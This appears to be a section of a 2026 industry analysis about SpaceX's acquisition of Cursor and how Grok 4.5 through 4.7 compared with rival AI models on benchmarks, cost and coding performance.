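3. On 14 August the deal closed, and Cursor's owners received SpaceX shares.

The April deal worked like an option to buy Cursor, but declining was unusually expensive. SpaceX would owe $10 billion even if it walked away, so in June it was deciding whether to pay another $50 billion to own Cursor outright. It had eight weeks to see how well the two teams worked together first.

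The $60 billion price was about twice Cursor's November 2025 valuation of $29.3 billion, and a fifth more than the $50 billion at which Cursor was reportedly raising money in March. At the $1.77 trillion valuation of SpaceX's share sale, the price was about 3% of the combined company, much less than the 20% that SpaceX's shareholders had given up for xAI.

### What Cursor supplied

Cursor gave xAI training data, customers who already used coding tools, and people who knew how to build them. One of those people, Michael Truell, became chief product officer of the AI business.

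Cursor's data may have mattered most. While SpaceX was preparing Grok's next model, Musk wrote in a post reproduced by Backlist that "a lot of Cursor data was added" late in the model's training. He didn't say what the data contained, but a company like Cursor can see which suggestions programmers accept, reject or edit. xAI would have struggled to collect enough of this data itself, because even some of its own staff preferred to code with Claude.

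Grok 4.5 was the first model that SpaceXAI and Cursor trained together, according to Moon (2026) in *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*. Handyai describes Cursor as a "co-trainer", an unusual role for a business that builds tools on other companies' models.

The release dates complicate the case for the purchase. SpaceX released Grok 4.5 on 8 July, more than five weeks before the deal closed, although Axios called it SpaceX's first model since acquiring Cursor. Grok 4.6 followed on 12 August, two days before the closing. SpaceX therefore got much of the technical help under the April partnership. It paid the extra $50 billion for Cursor's customers, staff and future data, and to keep all of them away from competitors.

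The joint work also put an old copy of Cursor's own code into Grok 4.5's training data by mistake, handyai reports, citing a footnote in Cursor's announcement. This gave Grok an unfair advantage on CursorBench, Cursor's test of coding ability, and Cursor left those scores out of the launch. Cursor deserves some credit for disclosing the error, but the episode is a reason to put more trust in outside tests.

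Some Cursor employees left before or soon after SpaceX's acquisition of the company closed. *Not ‘Used to Losing’* (Pearl, 2026) reports that The Information counted 45 departures between April and late August. Cursor was also hiring quickly then and its total staff grew, so the departures alone don't show that it was getting weaker.

### OpenAI withdraws its models, then returns

The purchase put Cursor in an awkward position because many of its customers used it with models made by SpaceX's competitors. In August OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor, citing its experience of Musk's companies breaking contracts. OpenAI lifted the restriction on 2 December.

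OpenAI's complaint was partly about distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of another company's model. Musk had said in court in April that xAI "partly" used OpenAI's models this way to develop Grok, and argued that AI companies generally do this to one another. If Cursor's programmers were sending their work to an OpenAI model through software that SpaceX owned, OpenAI had reason to worry that SpaceX could collect the answers.

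The dispute showed that SpaceX could own Cursor and still lose some of what attracted programmers to it. A customer who wanted OpenAI's models could use them through Codex instead. The reversal in December solved that problem, but Cursor still sold access to models that competed with Grok.

### What changed in the models

Almost everything known about the technical rebuild comes from Musk, SpaceX or Cursor. Outsiders can test a finished model but can't inspect its training. The table groups the changes by who described them.

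| Change | Model | Who described it |
|---|---|---|
| New base model with 1.5 trillion parameters, three times as many as before | Grok 4.5 | Musk |
| Data from Cursor added late in training | Grok 4.5 | Musk |
| Design optimised for Nvidia's Blackwell chips | Grok 4.5 | Musk |
| Longer supplementary training, better engineering data, more reinforcement learning | Grok 4.6 | SpaceX |
| Another new and larger base model | Grok 4.7 | Cursor and SpaceX |
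| Longer reinforcement learning on tasks that take many hours | Grok 4.7 | Cursor and SpaceX |

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. A model with more of them can usually store more knowledge but costs more to train and run. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to success. This suits coding well because a computer can run the model's code and check whether it works.

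Musk called the 1.5-trillion-parameter model V9-Medium. He didn't identify it as Grok 4.5 in that post, but it is almost certainly the model Grok 4.5 runs on, because the two have the same reported size and both used Cursor's data. Grok 4.6 apparently used the same base, since the improvements SpaceX listed, as 9to5Mac reports, all came from later stages of training.

Musk wrote in March that xAI was being rebuilt "from the foundations up". In a technical sense it was, because SpaceX replaced the base model twice between July and September. Deutscher points out that AI companies often reuse a base model across several releases, so this was fast. However, every leading developer trains new base models from time to time, and Musk has not made clear whether V9-Medium came out of the rebuild or was planned before it.

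There is less evidence that SpaceX rebuilt the software that trains Grok. Preparing a model for Blackwell chips, which are newer than the H100s in the original Colossus, probably required some changes. But SpaceX doesn't appear to have published an account of a new training system.

Artificial Analysis (2026), which publishes the Intelligence Index, found that Grok 4.5 could take in at most 500,000 tokens at once, half as many as its predecessor, Grok 4.3. On a test of factual knowledge, Grok 4.5 answered 52% of questions correctly, up from 35% for Grok 4.3. But its "hallucination rate", the share of the remaining questions on which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer, rose from 25% to 54%.

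At those rates, Grok 4.3 answered 35 of every 100 questions correctly and about 16 wrongly, and declined to answer 49. Grok 4.5 answered 52 correctly and about 26 wrongly, and declined 22. This is still an improvement if a wrong answer does no more harm than a right one does good. But xAI lost a strength, because its March model had made up the fewest facts of any model tested.

### Renting computers to Anthropic

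SpaceX rented some of its computing capacity to Reflection AI and to Anthropic, the company it most wanted to catch in coding. That Anthropic rented it is good evidence that SpaceX could build data centres good enough for a leading AI developer. It also suggests that computing power wasn't Grok's main constraint, since SpaceX probably wouldn't have rented out chips its own researchers urgently needed.

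Renting out chips doesn't show that SpaceX had given up on Grok. The company released three new models between July and September, and it could train them on some chips while it rented out others. The rentals also don't prove that few people wanted to use Grok, because renting out a particular set of chips can be a better use of them, especially for a division that was losing so much money.

The arrangement also made it harder for Grok to catch up, because Anthropic could use the extra capacity to improve Claude or serve more customers.

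### How close did Grok get?

Between March and August, Grok closed most of the gap, as measured by the Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis changed the index's tests during the year, so scores in the table below are directly comparable only within a row.

The 7 June scores come from the ranking reproduced in MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026). In mid-June, Artificial Analysis (2026) listed the leaders on the harder version that followed. The August scores come from Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026).

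| Date in 2026 | Grok | Leading rival | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Grok 4.20: 48 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4: 57 | 9 |
| 7 June | Grok 4.3: 53 | Claude Opus 4.8: 61 | 8 |
| Mid-June, harder version | Grok 4.3: 38 | Claude Fable 5: 60 | 22 |
| 8 July | Grok 4.5: 54 | Claude Fable 5: 60 | 6 |
| 12 August | Grok 4.6: 61 | Claude Opus 5: 63 | 2 |

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 57 in March and again in June, so the first two rows use the same scale, or nearly the same. In those three months xAI improved Grok by five points but closed the gap by only one, because its competitors also improved.

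Opus 4.8 led Grok 4.3 by eight points on the old version and by 18 on June's harder version, although neither model had changed. The fall in the gap from nine points in March to six in July therefore understates how much Grok had improved. Grok 4.5 scored 16 points more than Grok 4.3 on the harder version, by far the largest jump of the year.

Musk described Grok 4.5 as "an Opus-class model, but faster, more token-efficient and lower cost". Independent results mostly support this description, apart from the claim about speed. Grok 4.5 scored two points lower than Opus 4.8, was priced over 60% lower, and used over 60% fewer tokens per task.

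Grok 4.5 ranked fourth on the day of its release, but three other releases pushed it down to about seventh in nine days. By 17 July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 59, the Chinese company Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 57 and another version of GPT-5.6 55, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026).

Grok 4.6 then tied with GPT-5.6 Sol in August, with 61 points. Artificial Analysis puts its improvement over Grok 4.5 at five points. Comparing its score directly with Grok 4.5's 54 overstates the gain, because scores for several existing models had also risen by about two points since July. Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) counted SpaceX and Meta among the leading AI developers again.

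The causes of the recovery are hard to separate. Between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5, SpaceX tripled the size of the model, added Cursor's data and changed many of the people in charge. Raschka (2026), who tracks the designs of language models, warns that a difference in scores doesn't show which choice produced it. The size of the model and the Cursor data are more direct explanations than the new managers, some of whom had been in their jobs for only a few weeks.

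### Did Musk's forecast about coding come true?

Musk had said in March that xAI would probably overtake its competitors in coding by the middle of 2026. It overtook OpenAI about a week late, but he was wrong about Anthropic.

The gap he had to close was probably larger than the overall scores suggested. Grok 4.20 scored 42.2 on Artificial Analysis's Coding Index in March. MEO Advisors' *AA Coding Index* (2026) lists GPT-5.4 at 57.2 as of 7 June. GPT-5.4 was already available in March, so if the test didn't change in between, Grok was about 15 points behind it in coding, compared with nine overall. In June, no Grok model was among the top 13, whose scores ranged from 59.1 for GPT-5.5 to 45.6.

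A month later Grok 4.5 scored 76 on a newer measure, the Coding Agent Index. Artificial Analysis ranked it third, level with GPT-5.5 and just below Fable 5. The average task cost $2.49 with Grok, compared with $5.07 with GPT-5.5 and $11.80 with Fable 5.

That test measures coding agents, not just models. An agent is a model plus a harness, the software that gives the model tools, shows it files and lets it run programs. Artificial Analysis tested Grok in Grok Build, GPT-5.5 in Codex and Fable 5 in Claude Code, which are the harnesses made by each model's own company. Most customers would use the models this way, so it is a fair test of the products.

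Grok looked weaker when every model ran in the same neutral harness, the software around the model. On DeepSWE, a software engineering test, it scored 53% to Fable 5's 70%, handyai reports. Some of Grok's success on the other measure may therefore have come from a good harness, the kind of work Cursor specialised in.

Even the tie with OpenAI was brief, because GPT-5.6 came out within two days of Grok 4.5. Musk had forecast that xAI would overtake its competitors, and it did not. But it came much closer than a sceptic would have expected in March, when the coding team had just lost its leader and Musk had already misjudged many deadlines.

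### What Musk told Cursor's staff

In August, around when the Cursor deal closed, Musk reportedly told Cursor's staff that his AI company had "fallen behind". He called Tesla and SpaceX dominant by contrast and said Grok needed to catch up. Pearl takes this account from The Information, which spoke to five anonymous insiders. The Information also reported Musk as saying that he "wasn't used to losing", but this is its summary and may not be his exact wording.

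Surprisingly, Musk was still describing xAI as losing when Artificial Analysis had just placed Grok 4.6 level with OpenAI's best model. But he was reportedly talking about Grok's market position, and a good test score doesn't bring customers by itself. Programmers who were happy with Claude Code had little reason to switch to a model that scored slightly lower, unless they cared a lot about price. Musk might also have wanted to motivate recent hires.

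His remarks are more credible than most of his public statements about Grok because he was speaking privately and admitting a weakness. They also show that, five months after he announced the rebuild, he didn't consider it finished. Musk reportedly praised Anthropic at the same meeting.

### Grok 4.7 and the harder tests

Musk was far more optimistic in public that same month. Axios reported that he predicted Grok 4.7 would arrive in three to four weeks and "exceed all current models". It arrived nearly six weeks later, on 21 September, and didn't beat all of those models.

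The following results come from Cursor, which helped train the model and now belongs to SpaceX. Cursor had an interest in choosing tests on which Grok did well, so the results where Grok lost are the most convincing. AA-Briefcase scores are chess-style ratings, and the other scores are percentages.

| Test | Kind of work | Grok 4.6 | Grok 4.7 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
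| CursorBench 4.0 | Software engineering | 40.4% | 46.3% | 41.7% | 51.8% |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | Software engineering | 65.2% | 71.0% | 72.7% | 70.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Long tasks on a command line | 20.3% | 37.6% | 37.3% | 57.9% |
| AA-Briefcase 1.1 | Office work lasting hours | 1,546 | 1,657 | 1,487 | 1,678 |
| EEBench | Electrical engineering | 53.0% | 64.0% | 39.4% | 56.4% |
| Harvey Legal Agent | Legal work | 15.8% | 19.6% | 2.5% | 6.7% |
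| HealthBench Professional | Clinical reasoning | 48.5% | 56.7% | 60.5% | 62.1% |

Grok 4.7 beat Fable 5.1 on three of the seven tests and lost on four. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available when Musk made his prediction, beat Grok on two. Grok had improved on every test, though, and was clearly ahead of both rivals in legal work and electrical engineering.

Cursor's choice of models for comparison makes Grok look slightly better. OpenAI had released a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, by 9 September, when it tied with Fable 5.1 for first place on both of Artificial Analysis's main indices (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Cursor left Astra out of its main table but compared it with Grok on a separate test of office work, which Grok won. Deutscher reports that Astra beat Grok 4.7 on EEBench.

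Deutscher also writes that Grok 4.7 was cheaper than its rivals on CursorBench, at $4.69 per task. But it solved fewer problems than Fable 5.1, 46% compared with about 52%.

The Terminal-Bench results suggest that easier tests understated Grok's remaining gap, since a test can't distinguish the best models from good ones when most score close to the maximum. In August, Grok 4.6 scored 88.4% on version 2.1, about the same as the leading models. On version 4.0, which has tasks that take several hours, it scored 20.3%, while GPT-5.6 Sol, its equal on the Intelligence Index that month, scored 37.3%. Grok 4.7 reached Sol's level on version 4.0, but by then Fable 5.1 was 20 points ahead.

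Artificial Analysis made a similar change to the whole Intelligence Index in the autumn. Raschka explains that version 5.0 gives equal weight to office work, coding, science and general knowledge, and includes the harder Terminal-Bench. Scores fell sharply as a result. In late November, Artificial Analysis' *SpaceXAI* listed Grok 4.7 at 35 points and Grok 4.6 at 31, but these scores don't mean that the models had got worse since the summer.

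Grok 4.7 took more time and money to score those extra four points. At its highest setting, each task cost $7.77 and took 24 minutes, compared with $4.68 and about 12 minutes for Grok 4.6. But at its lowest setting, it matched Grok 4.6's 31 points for $2.92 a task. SpaceX had made Grok more capable and more efficient, but customers couldn't get the full benefit of both at once.

The best evidence of how Grok compared with its rivals by then is Artificial Analysis's median score for models in Grok 4.6's price range. That median was 43, which is 12 points above Grok 4.6 and eight above Grok 4.7, which costs the same per token. If the median comes from version 5.0, as it appears to, at least half of those models scored well above SpaceX's best.

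That comparison may be harsh. Artificial Analysis hadn't scored many older models on the new version, so the median probably describes mostly recent ones. Raschka found new totals for only 15 of the 87 models in his collection that the firm covers. Grok 4.7 was comfortably ahead of one of those, Mistral Large 4 from the French company Mistral, which scored 26.

Coding also makes up only a quarter of the index, so Grok could have been closer to the leaders there than its 35 points overall suggest. But on 18 November Google released another model, Gemini 4 Neon, while SpaceX's best was still the two-month-old Grok 4.7.
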